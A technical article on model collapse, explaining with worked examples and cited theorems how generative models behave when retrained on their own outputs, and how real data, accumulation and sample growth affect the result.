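### Which model the fakes come from

In the earlier ferret example, with φ = 0.2, an outside generator that never drew ferrets held the model's output at 0.8 ferrets per thousand images instead of the true 1. If the fakes come from the model itself, and the model starts out drawing no ferrets, the rate is 0.8 after one round, 0.96 after two and 0.992 after three. Even at φ = 0.9, the rate reaches 0.65 after ten rounds and keeps rising.

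A training set can contain both sorts of fakes. Suppose each round uses 40% real samples, 50% from the latest model and 10% from a fixed outside generator g. Setting p(t+1) equal to p(t) gives the fixed point

p = 0.8p* + 0.2g.

The model converges to the mixture of real samples and outside fakes that the developer would get by throwing out the model's own fakes. These fakes slow convergence but don't change the limit, which depends only on the ratio of outside fakes to real samples.

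Fakes from older versions of the model are more of a problem. Suppose the developer starts with one batch of real data and a first model with error e, then adds an equally large batch from each new model and keeps all the earlier batches. The second model trains on one real batch and one batch from the first model, so its error is e/2. The third trains on batches with errors 0, e and e/2, which average e/2, so its error is also e/2, as is that of every later model. If the fake shares were the same but all the fakes came from the latest model, the error of model t would be e/t.

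Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, that if each earlier round keeps a fixed weight relative to the others, the learned distribution stops changing and cannot converge to the target. A developer can avoid this by giving old fakes less weight over time or by using only the latest ones. Accumulation can still make sense with finite samples, where its purpose is to limit noise.

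### When the model family is too small

Real models cannot represent every distribution. Let θ* be the parameter setting that maximises the expected log-likelihood of real data, so that p_θ* is the closest member of the family to the target. With λ fakes per real sample, retraining a model with parameters θ means choosing new parameters θ′ to maximise

E_{p*}[log p_θ′] + λE_{p_θ}[log p_θ′].

The first term is largest at θ′ = θ* by definition. If the current model is already at θ*, the second term is also largest there, because no distribution gives the samples of p_θ* a higher expected log-likelihood than p_θ* itself. Retraining therefore leaves the model at θ* for any λ, so the fixed point is now the best model in the family rather than the target.

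For the earlier target with humps at −2 and 2, the best single bell curve has mean 0 and variance 5. Suppose the first model has learned only the right-hand hump, with mean 2 and variance 1, and φ is 0.5. Maximum likelihood matches the mean and the average square of the training samples, so the next three models have means 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and variances 4, 4.75 and about 4.94. Errors in the mean and in the average square are multiplied by φ each round, so the models converge to the best single bell curve at every φ below 1, even though that curve fits the target poorly.

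### The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues

For other families, θ* could be an unstable fixed point, with small errors growing from round to round. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, gave conditions that rule this out:

- Unlimited data: both the real and the generated samples are unlimited in number.
- A good initial model: the starting parameters are close to θ*. The theorem does not say how close. Each round moves to the nearest local maximum of the objective, which corresponds to fine-tuning the previous model and not to training from scratch.
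- Curvature: near θ*, the expected log-likelihood of real data is a smooth function of the parameters, and at θ* it curves downward in every direction with curvature at least κ. (Bertrand and colleagues write α for κ.) The best parameters are thus at the top of a rounded peak, not on a flat ridge.
- Smoothness: near θ*, the curvature of log p_θ(x) with respect to the parameters changes by at most L when the sample x moves by one unit.
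- Few enough fakes: λ(1 + Lε/κ) < 1/2, where ε is the Wasserstein-1 distance from p_θ* to the target, the average distance that probability mass has to travel.

L and ε matter because the fakes come from the model and not from the target, so the two parts of the objective have different curvatures. At θ*, these curvatures differ by at most Lε. Under these conditions, the parameters converge to θ*, and their distance from it eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Since Lε/κ cannot be negative, the conditions require λ to be below one half and φ below one third.

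The curvature condition is doubtful for large neural networks, in which many parameter settings often encode the same distribution, leaving directions with no curvature at all. The limit of one third has a different weakness, which is that it comes from the method of proof. If the family contains the target, ε is zero, and a small error in the parameters is multiplied each round by

λ/(1 + λ) = λ − λ² + λ³ − …,

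which equals φ, just as in the recursion for a perfect learner. The proof bounds this series by making every sign positive. The result is λ/(1 − λ), which is below 1 only if λ is below one half. At φ = 0.3, for example, the proof guarantees that the error shrinks by a quarter per round, when it actually shrinks by 70%.

Ferbach and colleagues removed the limit by taking out the factor 1/(1 + λ) before bounding the series. With r = Lε/κ, which has to be below 1, their bound on the factor per round becomes

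φ(1 + r)/(1 − φr).

This is below 1 whenever φ < 1/(1 + 2r). For r = 0.1, the theorem now covers fake shares up to 83%, compared with 31% before, and for r = 0.01, up to 98%, compared with 33%. As the best model approaches the target, r goes to zero and the condition allows every share below 1. The condition also agrees with the bell curve example. With a suitable choice of parameters, the curvature of a bell curve's log-likelihood does not depend on x, so L is zero and a poor fit does no harm.

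Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so retraining may still be stable when those conditions are not met. Neither paper measures r for a neural network, so the theory gives no numerical limit for any actual image generator.

Bertrand and colleagues also allowed for finite samples. If each round multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ < 1 and adds a new error of at most e, the total stays below e/(1 − ρ) plus what remains of the initial error, which shrinks every round. In their theorem, e falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size but rises very slowly with the number of rounds.

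### The image experiments of 2023

Bertrand and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ-64, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They used EDM, a strong diffusion model at the time, on both datasets, and two other generators only on CIFAR-10. After each round they kept all the real images, added λ fakes per real image from the latest model, and continued training the same network. The ratio λ ranged from 0 to 1, so φ was at most one half. They also tried training on fakes only. Each round used the same number of training images at every λ, so adding fakes did not increase the amount of training.

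The main measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the features an image classifier extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. In the plotted FID curves, training on fakes alone diverged for every model and dataset. EDM on CIFAR-10 remained stable at every ratio up to λ = 1, where half the training images are real. On the faces, EDM was stable for λ below 0.5 but seemed to diverge at λ = 1, even though sample faces at that ratio looked about as good as those from retraining on real images.

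Even when training was stable, EDM's precision (roughly, the share of generated images that resemble real ones) fell over the rounds at every ratio, while its recall (the share of real images that resemble generated ones) rose. For one of the other models, precision rose on CIFAR-10.

The threshold on the faces matches the theorem's φ = 1/3, but this only weakly supports the theorem, because that number comes from a loose step in the proof. A perfect learner with unlimited data would have converged at φ = 1/2 as well, so the rising FID probably comes from something the idealised recursion leaves out, such as sampling error, a poor fit or a flaw in how the model generates images. The experiments mattered at the time because Alemohammad and co-authors had emphasised the need for fresh real data in every round, and Bertrand and colleagues showed that a fixed real set could be enough to prevent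 divergence over the rounds they ran.

### Fakes presented as real in adversarial training

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns without computing likelihoods. One network, the generator, turns random noise into images. Another, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The two train against each other, and the generator changes to raise the discriminator's estimates for generated images.

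Now suppose that a share φ of the images labeled "real" actually comes from the current generator, whose distribution is p_g. The images labeled "real" then follow q = (1 − φ)p* + φp_g, and those labeled "fake" follow p_g. The best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = q(x)/(q(x) + p_g(x)).

Against this discriminator, the generator's objective, which it minimises, equals

−log 4 + 2·JSD(q, p_g).

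JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that is zero only when the two distributions agree. The minimum is therefore at q = p_g. Since

q − p_g = (1 − φ)(p* − p_g),

this requires p_g = p* for every φ below 1. The mislabeled images weaken the contrast that drives training, but they do not move the equilibrium. At φ = 1 the two sets of images have the same distribution, and every generator is an equilibrium.

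The weaker contrast can be useful because it keeps the ideal discriminator from classifying any image as fake with certainty. For an image that only the generator produces, the discriminator's output rises from 0 at φ = 0 to 0.33 at φ = 0.5. For an image that is twice as likely under the target as under the generator, the output falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

*Deceive D* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) used this to train GANs on small datasets. With few real images, a discriminator soon separates the training images from the fakes with near certainty, and its output gives the generator little guidance. The paper's method, Adaptive Pseudo Augmentation, replaces some of the discriminator's real images with generated ones, with a probability that starts at zero. Every four training steps, the method measures the share of real images that the discriminator classifies as real, then raises the probability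 by a small step if that share is above about 80% and lowers it if the share is below.

They applied the method to StyleGAN2, a leading GAN at the time, with subsets of the FFHQ faces at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Real training images | FID without the method | FID with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86.4 | 45.2 |
| 5,000 | 37.8 | 13.2 |
| 7,000 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| 70,000 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

FID also fell on small collections of cats, birds and anime portraits. Training on the 5,000 faces took about 1% longer. A constant probability of 0.5 gave an FID of 14.6 on those faces, so most of the gain does not depend on the adaptive rule. An existing method that randomly transforms the images did slightly better on the same faces, with an FID of 11.4, and combining the two methods lowered it to 8.4.

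The equilibrium argument explains why the mislabeled fakes need not bias the result, but it doesn't explain why they help. With unlimited data, they would only weaken the training signal. Like other fakes fitted to the developer's own data, they add no information, but they can keep the discriminator from becoming overconfident, which helps the GAN make better use of the real images. The gain almost disappears when the GAN is trained on all 70,000 images, which fits this explanation.

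### Several models training on one another

Web data contain the output of many models, and the developers of those models may all train on it. With unlimited samples and perfect learners, each model's new error is the weighted average of its sources' current errors, with real data contributing zero. If models A and B each train half on real data and half on the other's output, both errors fall to a quarter every two rounds. If A and B train only on each other's output, they swap errors every round indefinitely. If a third model, C, trains on 90% real data and 10% output from that B, its error is always a tenth of B's error in the previous round.

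Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out the finite-sample case. They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. In each round, every learner trains only on data newly generated by its sources. Real data and models that have stopped training are sources that never change. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its risk to the risk of the same procedure with equally many real samples grows without bound.

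A learner is cut off if no chain of arrows leads to it from an unchanging source. Wu and colleagues proved that a learner collapses if and only if it is cut off or a chain of arrows leads to it from a cut-off learner. In the example, A and B are cut off when they train only on each other. Sampling noise then adds to their errors in every round, and nothing corrects those errors. C collapses too, even though 90% of its data are real. A single model retraining on its own output avoids collapse if and only if unchanging data also enter every round.

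The theorem covers linear regression and, for large samples, a broad class of estimators that minimise an average loss. It assumes that every arrow represents at least a fixed share of the receiving model's data. For regression, it also assumes that the number of samples per round does not grow too fast and that the models are of comparable quality when trained on real data.

Collapse in this sense can be very slow. C inherits a tenth of B's error, and so a hundredth of B's squared error. If each round adds as much squared error to B as a single fit to real data would have, C inherits that amount only after about a hundred rounds.

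Wu and colleagues simulated two networks of models that differed by one connection. In the first, a frozen model supplied data to four learners, directly or through one another, and one learner also received real data. After 50 rounds, all the risk ratios were still below 5. In the second, the frozen model resumed training, using only the output of one of its own students. These two models were now cut off from real data, and all the others were downstream of them. The ratios rose roughly in a straight line, and the largest passed 80. GANs trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 in the same two networks showed the same contrast in FID, although the theorem does not cover GANs.

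A model can avoid collapse in this sense without reaching the target, because a frozen model counts as an unchanging source despite its errors. Suppose a frozen model has parameters estimated from 1,000 real samples, and a student re-estimates them each round from 1,000 of the frozen model's outputs. The student's risk stays at about twice that of training on 1,000 real samples, so it does not collapse. But the frozen model is an outside generator for the student, and further rounds never remove its error.

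## Sampling error when each round replaces the last

With unlimited samples, a perfect learner that retrains partly on its own output converges to the target if every round includes some real data. Finite samples add a new random error in each round. Under replacement, the developer discards the old data, so this error passes into the next generator, and only fresh real data can correct it.

### A token that is missed once never returns

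Suppose the model is a table of token frequencies. In round 1, the developer counts the tokens in a real sample of size n. In each later round, the developer draws n tokens from the latest table and replaces the table with their counts, so φ is 1. If a token has count k in one round, its count in the next is binomial, with n draws and probability k/n. The expected count is still k, so the loop has no bias, but the actual count changes at random with no tendency to return to its earlier values.

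If a token's count in a sample reaches zero, the token has probability zero in every later round. A token that makes up 1/n of real text has a 37% chance of being absent from a first sample of n tokens, and a token five times as common has a 0.7% chance. Tokens drop out one after another until only one is left.

Because a token's expected count never changes, its expected final count equals k, its count in the real sample. The final count is either n or zero, so the expected final count is also n times the token's chance of being the survivor. That chance is therefore k/n. Averaged over all possible real samples, each token survives with its original probability, so a word that makes up 3% of the language ends up as the only word in 3% of runs.

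Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, and it is slow when n is large. The probability that two tokens drawn from the model differ, a simple measure of diversity, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. For n = 1,000, it halves in about 690 rounds. With the same n, if the language has only two tokens and they start out equally common, one of them disappears after about 1,400 rounds on average.

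### A bell curve that narrows

Suppose the developer fits a bell curve with a known mean, estimating only the variance from n samples per round. Each round multiplies the current variance by a random factor that averages 1. The expected variance never changes, but a typical run loses variance, as in the earlier example of a spread that grows or shrinks by half. The logarithm of the variance drops by about 1/n per round on average, so after t rounds a typical variance is about e^(−t/n) times the original.

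*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves that the fitted variance tends to zero in probability while its expected squared error, ((1 + 2/n)^t − 1)σ⁴, grows without limit. With n = 100 and t = 1,000 rounds, the median variance is less than 0.005% of the original, but the expected squared error is about 400 million σ⁴. Almost all of that error comes from extremely rare runs in which the variance becomes enormous.

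If the developer also estimates the mean, the mean wanders too. According to *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the loss of information. Estimating the variance therefore doubles the rate of loss compared with knowing it. The divergence between the model after t fits, p_t, and the target shows why. If the target is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², it is

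KL(p_t ‖ p*) = ½[μ_t²/σ² + (σ_t²/σ² − 1) − log(σ_t²/σ²)].

With unbiased variance estimates, the expected value of μ_t² is σ²t/n, the middle term averages zero, and the last term averages about t/n. The mean and the variance therefore each add t/(2n). The ICML paper also proves that no estimator can fundamentally improve on this rate of loss, so the only remedy is information from outside the loop.

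Distributions of counts also collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) examines the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts such as the number of calls an office receives in an hour. Once all n samples in a round are zero, the estimated rate is zero and stays there. This is certain to happen eventually, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to n.

### The *Nature* paper of 2024

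*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made these effects widely known. It distinguishes early from late model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has a much smaller variance.

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error: finite samples, a model family that cannot represent the distribution, and an imperfect training procedure. They consider finite samples the main source. Their theory includes the token argument above and a theorem about bell curves in any number of dimensions. Under the theorem, if each generation estimates the mean and covariance without bias from a fixed number of samples, the covariance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected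 squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

Their general set-up allows mixing in the previous round's data and the original data, but both theoretical results set those shares to zero, so they cover only φ = 1. The abstract's warning is broader, about "indiscriminate use of model-generated content in training". The published text at first misstated the zero-share condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

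For the language experiment, they used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.) The model then read each block of 64 tokens in the original training set and wrote the next 64. These continuations formed a new training set of the same size, on which the researchers fine-tuned the next model. They repeated the whole experiment five times in each of two versions:

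- **No original data:** with five passes through the data per generation, the models still learned part of the task but lost 20 to 28 perplexity points.
- **10% original data:** with ten passes, and a new random tenth of the original data in each generation, the models deteriorated only slightly.

Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more text that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, the continuation of a prompt about the architecture of English parish churches was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To check whether repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, but this made later models worse and doubled the perplexity compared with the original.

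The experiment shows that such a loop can damage a language model, but it does not isolate the random walk in the theorems. The models generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and selects a highly probable one, instead of sampling at random. Each round therefore also pushed the text in the same direction, toward probable wording. The two versions differed in the number of passes as well as in the original data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the 10% alone. Both versions also received some real information, because the prompts were original text and the researchers used real validation data to choose the base model for later generations.

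Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve access to original data and keep obtaining new data that no language model wrote. To follow the second recommendation, developers need to know how much new data is enough.

### What fresh real data change

In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty analyze this sampling error for token frequencies. In each round, the developer draws n new samples, each of which is real with probability 1 − φ and otherwise comes from the latest model. The developer cannot tell real samples from generated ones, counts them all equally and then discards them.

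Take one token with true probability θ, and let V be the variance of the model's estimate θ̂ after the previous round. In the new round, each sample is this token with probability

m = (1 − φ)θ + φθ̂.

The new estimate has two sources of variance. First, m itself varies, because θ̂ does, and its variance is φ²V. Second, counting n samples adds a variance of m(1 − m)/n. On average m(1 − m) equals θ(1 − θ) − φ²V, so the new variance is

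V_new = θ(1 − θ)/n + φ²V(n − 1)/n.

Since the estimates are unbiased, adding up the variances of all tokens gives the expected squared error R_t after t rounds of retraining:

R_t = R₀ + φ²·((n − 1)/n)·R_{t−1}.

R₀ is the error of the first model, which trained on n real samples. Every round adds R₀ in new sampling error and keeps slightly less than φ² of the old error. The total settles where the two balance:

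R_∞ = R₀/(1 − φ²(n − 1)/n).

For n = 1,000, in multiples of R₀:

| φ | Error after 10 rounds | Long-run error | Error if the developer could train on each round's real samples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.73 | 5.24 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 47.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 1,000 | – |

At φ = 1, the long-run error is nR₀, the expected error of a model that always produces the same token, chosen with the original probabilities. Larger samples do not reduce this error, because R₀ is proportional to 1/n and so nR₀ stays the same. For any fixed φ below 1, the long-run error is close to R₀/(1 − φ²) when n is large, so it falls in proportion to 1/n.

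Bakshi and Chakraborty say the process collapses whenever its long-run error exceeds R₀, which happens at every φ above zero when sample sizes are constant. If collapse instead means that the long-run error does not shrink to zero as the sample size grows, the process collapses only at φ = 1.

The last column shows that keeping the fakes gives a lower error than removing them. At φ = 0.5, a developer who removed every fake would have 500 real samples per round and an error of 2R₀, compared with 1.33R₀ with the fakes kept. The fakes help because they come from a model that learned from the real samples of earlier rounds, so they carry some of the information in data the developer has discarded. For large n, keeping them divides the error by 1 + φ, which is almost 2 at high fake shares.

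The real share also matters much less in the short run. After ten rounds, the error is 9.9R₀ with 1% real data and 10.9R₀ with none. The twentyfold difference in the long-run errors takes thousands of rounds to develop, so a ten-round experiment can hardly show whether a small real share is enough.

### How fast the samples have to grow

A developer can also reduce sampling error by using more samples in each round. Without any fresh real data, this can only limit the damage. Take the estimate of a mean when the variance is 1. After a first fit to n real samples and further fits to n₁, n₂ and so on fakes, the expected squared error is

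1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

If every sample has size n, the error after T fits is T/n, which grows without limit as T increases. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that, for unbiased estimators, keeping the error bounded requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds t, for example as t^(1+s) with s > 0. Doubling the sample in each round keeps the total error below 2/n, twice the error of the first fit. With n_t = nt², it stays below 2.65/n.

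Linear growth, n_t = nt, narrowly fails this test. The error grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, and after a million rounds of fakes it is about 15 times the error of the first fit. The threshold determines what happens over infinitely many rounds, but a developer who retrains twenty times would barely notice it.

The sample size n_t must grow faster when the estimator is biased, because biases in the same direction add up across rounds, while random errors partly cancel. If the bias of each fit is as large as its typical random error, about 1/√n_t, the sum of the biases stays finite only if n_t grows faster than t².

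*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* also calculates how often a synthetic round improves the estimate by luck. When estimating the mean, one round with as many generated samples as real ones brings the estimate closer to the truth in 35% of cases. This probability rises with more generated samples but stays below 50%. The average error still increases, which is consistent with the rule that a closed loop adds no information.

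With fresh real data, growing samples do much more. If sample sizes vary, the recursion becomes

R_t = n₀R₀/n_t + φ_t²·((n_t − 1)/n_t)·R_{t−1},

where n₀ is the size of the first real sample and φ_t is the fake share in round t. At a constant φ below 1, any growth in n_t, however slow, takes the error to zero as long as n_t goes to infinity. New sampling errors get smaller and old ones fade by at least a factor of φ² per round.

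Ensuring that every model beats its predecessor is harder. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that growing the sample size by slightly more than a factor of 1/(1 − φ²) per round is enough. This factor is 1.33 at φ = 0.5 and 5.3 at φ = 0.9. At the second rate, a developer who started with 1,000 samples would use more than four million in the fifth round of retraining.

### When the real share shrinks

If the web fills with generated text faster than people write, the real share of new data may keep falling. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that the error still goes to zero under two conditions:

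- The real shares 1 − φ_t add up to infinity over all rounds.
- The reciprocals 1/n_t have a finite sum.

The first condition ensures that the effect of every past error on the model eventually fades away, as with unlimited samples. The second keeps the total of new sampling errors finite. A real share of 1/t with n_t growing as t² satisfies both.

In that example, the number of real samples per round is t²/t = t, which keeps growing even as their share vanishes. Whenever both conditions hold, the number of real samples per round cannot stay below a fixed limit. If a round never contained more than C real samples, 1/n_t would be at least (1 − φ_t)/C, and the reciprocals would add up to infinity along with the real shares, which the conditions rule out. The result therefore applies when real data keep increasing but are outnumbered, not when they run out. The conditions are sufficient but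 not necessary. When the developer keeps old data, Turgeman and Tirer instead require that the real share of each batch times the batch's weight in the pool add up to infinity.

In this model, training with a constant sample size always fails if the real share shrinks to zero. As φ_t approaches 1, the expected error approaches nR₀, the same limit as with no fresh data. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* also proves that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. For bell curves, it shows that a constant share always beats a decaying one if both use the same total amount of real data.

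Suppose a developer has 5,000 real samples to spread over 100 rounds of 1,000 samples each. Under the token recursion, using 5% real data in every round gives the last model an error of about 10R₀. Using 10% in the first fifty rounds and none afterwards gives about 54R₀. The reverse order, with none in the first fifty rounds and 10% in the last fifty, gives 5.2R₀. Constant mixing is therefore better than decaying mixing, but it isn't the best schedule if only the last model counts, because recent real data correct more of that model's error than old real data do.

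Bakshi and Chakraborty simulated a table of 50 tokens over 200 rounds, and the results agreed with their theory. When the real share fell as fast as 1/t², the error did not go to zero, but it still ended below R₀ when the number of samples grew as t³.

They also trained a small GPT-2-style language model on about 34,000 film plots from Wikipedia, starting with 1,000 plots. When they used only generated plots after the first round, test perplexity rose sharply, even though the number of plots grew linearly. In the simple models, sampling error would have grown only logarithmically, so something else probably contributed, such as errors in training or text generation. At least one version with fresh plots improved over the rounds. But the paper contradicts itself about which version improved, and gives the real share in one version as both a quarter and three quarters, so the experiment doesn't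 test the formula.

### The claim that one data point is enough

In May, King's College London (2026) announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* that as little as one data point from the outside world prevents collapse "in all cases". In June, Caswell (2026) reported in the Tom's Guide article *The internet is full of AI slop* that tiny amounts of real human data may keep AI from degrading itself. The underlying research is *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025). *Physical Review Letters* published the final version in 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author.

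The result concerns exponential families, in which the logarithm of a sample's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features of the sample, plus a constant. Token tables and bell curves are examples. The assumptions in the preprint are:

- The features are bounded, which excludes the bell curve.
- In every round, the developer fits the model by maximum likelihood to M samples from the latest model and m samples from an outside distribution q, and then discards them all.
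- M is large, so the parameters move in small steps and the theory can treat their movement as a continuous random process.
- The formula below has a finite total, so that it describes a probability distribution.

Without outside data (m = 0), the model always collapses, and its expected entropy, a measure of diversity, falls faster if it has more parameters. With outside data, the parameters θ never stop moving, but the long-run probability of finding them at a given value is proportional to

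exp(−2m·KL(q ‖ p_θ)).

M does not appear in this formula, so one real sample has the same effect among a thousand fakes as among a billion. Adding fakes reduces the real sample's influence on the parameters in each round, but it also reduces the variance of the random steps caused by sampling error, and both shrink in proportion to 1/M.

Preventing collapse in this sense is far from learning the target. Take a coin with true probability q of heads, where the model's only parameter is its estimate p of that probability. The long-run density of p is proportional to

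p^(2mq − 1)·(1 − p)^(2m(1 − q) − 1).

For a fair coin and one real toss per round, both exponents in the density are zero, so in the long run every estimate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The model does not get stuck on heads or tails, but it has learned nothing about the coin. If the true probability of heads is 10%, still with one real toss per round, the estimate is below 1% almost half the time.

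With m real samples per round, the variance of the estimate is q(1 − q)/(2m + 1), which agrees with the recursion of Bakshi and Chakraborty for large samples. One real sample per round reduces the expected squared error to a third of its value under full collapse, and a hundred reduce it to 1/201. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of real samples per round, and one is too few for an accurate estimate.

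The developer also has to draw a new real sample in each round. If the developer reused one toss that came up heads, q would make heads certain, the formula would have no finite total, and the model would eventually produce only heads.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior (a built-in preference for certain parameter values, which many training methods add as regularisation) can also prevent collapse. Without outside data, however, the long-run density of the parameters is proportional to the square of the prior, so it does not depend on the original data. In their Poisson example, outside data prevented collapse but an exponential prior did not.

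According to the preprint, the benefit of outside data depends on the model and on q, so "in all cases" is a stronger claim than the preprint makes. In an article for the physics institute ICTP that shares the paper's title, *Lost in Retraining*, Foffano says more carefully that a little outside data is enough to keep the output varied. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes. According to King's College London, the team saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

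### A distance that takes rare outcomes seriously

Rare tokens barely affect the expected squared error, as with the population risk. Suppose a language has K equally common tokens, and a model uses only half of them, equally often. The Euclidean distance between the two frequency tables is 1/√K. With 50,000 tokens this is only 0.0045, even though half the vocabulary is missing.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Fisher-Rao distance. For two distributions p and r, this is the arccosine of the sum of √(p_i·r_i) over all outcomes i. It equals π/2 whenever the distributions don't overlap, however many outcomes there are. In the paper's set-up, the developer keeps the old data and adds μ new human samples for each fake one, so μ is 1/λ. The probability each trained model gives any outcome may also differ from the data's by up to η.

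They give a threshold for μ above which the model ends up within a certain Fisher-Rao distance of an equilibrium. If the model samples without altering its own probabilities, that equilibrium is the human distribution. The threshold requires, among other things, that μ times the smallest human probability exceed η. Otherwise, a persistent training error could lower the probability of the rarest outcome faster than human data restore it. If η stays fixed as K grows, their bound guarantees a distance of order 1/K when μ grows slightly faster than K^2.5. An earlier analysis using Euclidean distance had suggested that it would be enough for μ to grow in proportion to K.

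Taken literally, this means hundreds of billions of human samples per fake for 50,000 tokens, up to a constant. The theorem proves only that this much human data is sufficient, although Marchi and colleagues describe it as the minimum rate required. Even with no training error and unaltered sampling, the threshold is above 2K² human samples per fake. It can be far higher than necessary, because a perfect learner with unlimited data converges to the target at any positive share of real data.

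### Predicting the loss of a rare mode

The random walk is most dangerous for rare kinds of data because small counts vary more relative to their size. Suppose 5% of real samples belong to a rare mode and each round uses 128 samples, 40 of them real. A round then has 6.4 rare samples on average. By the recursion, the long-run standard deviation of a perfect learner's estimate of the rare share is about half the true share, so a drop to half the true share is not unusual.

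Neural networks are not perfect learners, and running long chains of retraining for every possible real share takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) instead uses single rounds to forecast the risk that a chain will fail. The method divides the data into a common region and a rare region, and marks off a core of the rare region's most typical examples. A chain counts as failed if, after six rounds, the generator gives the core less than half its true probability.

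The forecast has three steps. First, the researchers calculate the exact probability of every possible count of core samples in the next training set, given the current generator and the fixed numbers of real and generated samples. Next, they train many separate models for one round on sets with known counts and measure how often each model generates core samples. Finally, they combine these results to forecast six rounds, using the counts in each round to predict the next model and that model to predict the next counts.

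They finalized their forecasts before running the full chains. For nine of ten generators trained on two-dimensional data, the predicted failure risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, it was off by 16.4 points, because the model's outliers drifted from round to round in a way that a single round could not show.

In some experiments, the researchers also added random noise to fakes before reusing them. Noise can push common samples into the rare region and scatter typical rare samples out of its core. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, a loss that a developer would have missed by only counting bags.

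The method can estimate the risk to a known rare mode in a small dataset, but it cannot find rare modes that the developer has not already identified. The main experiments used only 128 training samples per round.

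## Sampling error when old data are kept

Under replacement, the next model trains only on the newest samples, so their sampling error affects it in full. If the developer keeps the old data, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool than the previous batch did when it was added, so its sampling error has less effect on the next model.

### Why the error stops growing

The developer again estimates the mean of a distribution with known variance σ². In round 1, the estimate is the average of n real samples. Each later round adds n fakes from the latest model, and the new estimate is the average of all samples so far. The sampling error of batch t, written ε_t, is the batch's average minus the mean of the distribution it came from, and its variance is σ²/n.

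Before round t, the pool holds t − 1 batches, and their average is the latest estimate, m_{t−1}. The new batch averages m_{t−1} + ε_t and makes up 1/t of the enlarged pool. Therefore

m_t = ((t − 1)/t)·m_{t−1} + (1/t)·(m_{t−1} + ε_t) = m_{t−1} + ε_t/t.

Under replacement the last term would be ε_t instead of ε_t/t. Adding up the variances of t rounds gives

- accumulation: (σ²/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),
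- replacement: (σ²/n)·t.

The sum in the first line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 2, 10 and 100 rounds, the squared error under accumulation is 1.25, 1.55 and 1.63 times that of the first model.

The factor depends only slightly on the batch sizes. If each batch is as large as the existing pool, so that the pool doubles every round, the limit is 1.5. If the batches are much smaller than the original real set, the limit approaches 2, and Turgeman and Tirer prove that it can't go higher.

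### Bounded is not the same as convergent

In the formula for m_t, the error of the real batch, ε_1, has a coefficient of 1 in every round. The real samples shrink to 1/t of the pool, but every fake comes from a model that already contains their error, so adding more fakes does not dilute it. Later errors only add to it. This is why *From Collapse to Improvement* can also state that accumulation without fresh real data cannot improve performance over the rounds.

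A developer who mistook the pool for real data would be badly overconfident. Suppose the surveyor from the earlier example measures 100 people, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and then runs 99 rounds of accumulation. The pool now has 10,000 heights. If all of them were real, the standard error of the mean would be 0.1 cm. Instead it is 1.28 cm, slightly worse than the 1 cm from the original 100 people.

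Each run's estimate converges, because after t rounds the sum of all future changes has a variance of only about σ²/(nt). The value it converges to almost certainly differs from the true one. *Context Collapse* proves the corresponding result for linear regression, where the fitted rule converges in almost every run, even if the inputs vary from round to round.

### The regression bound and the first experiments

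The factor π²/6 became known through Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They analysed linear regression in which each model supplies new noisy labels for the same n inputs. With d independent input variables of variance 1 and label noise of variance σ², the expected test error after t fits is

σ²d/(n − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t²).

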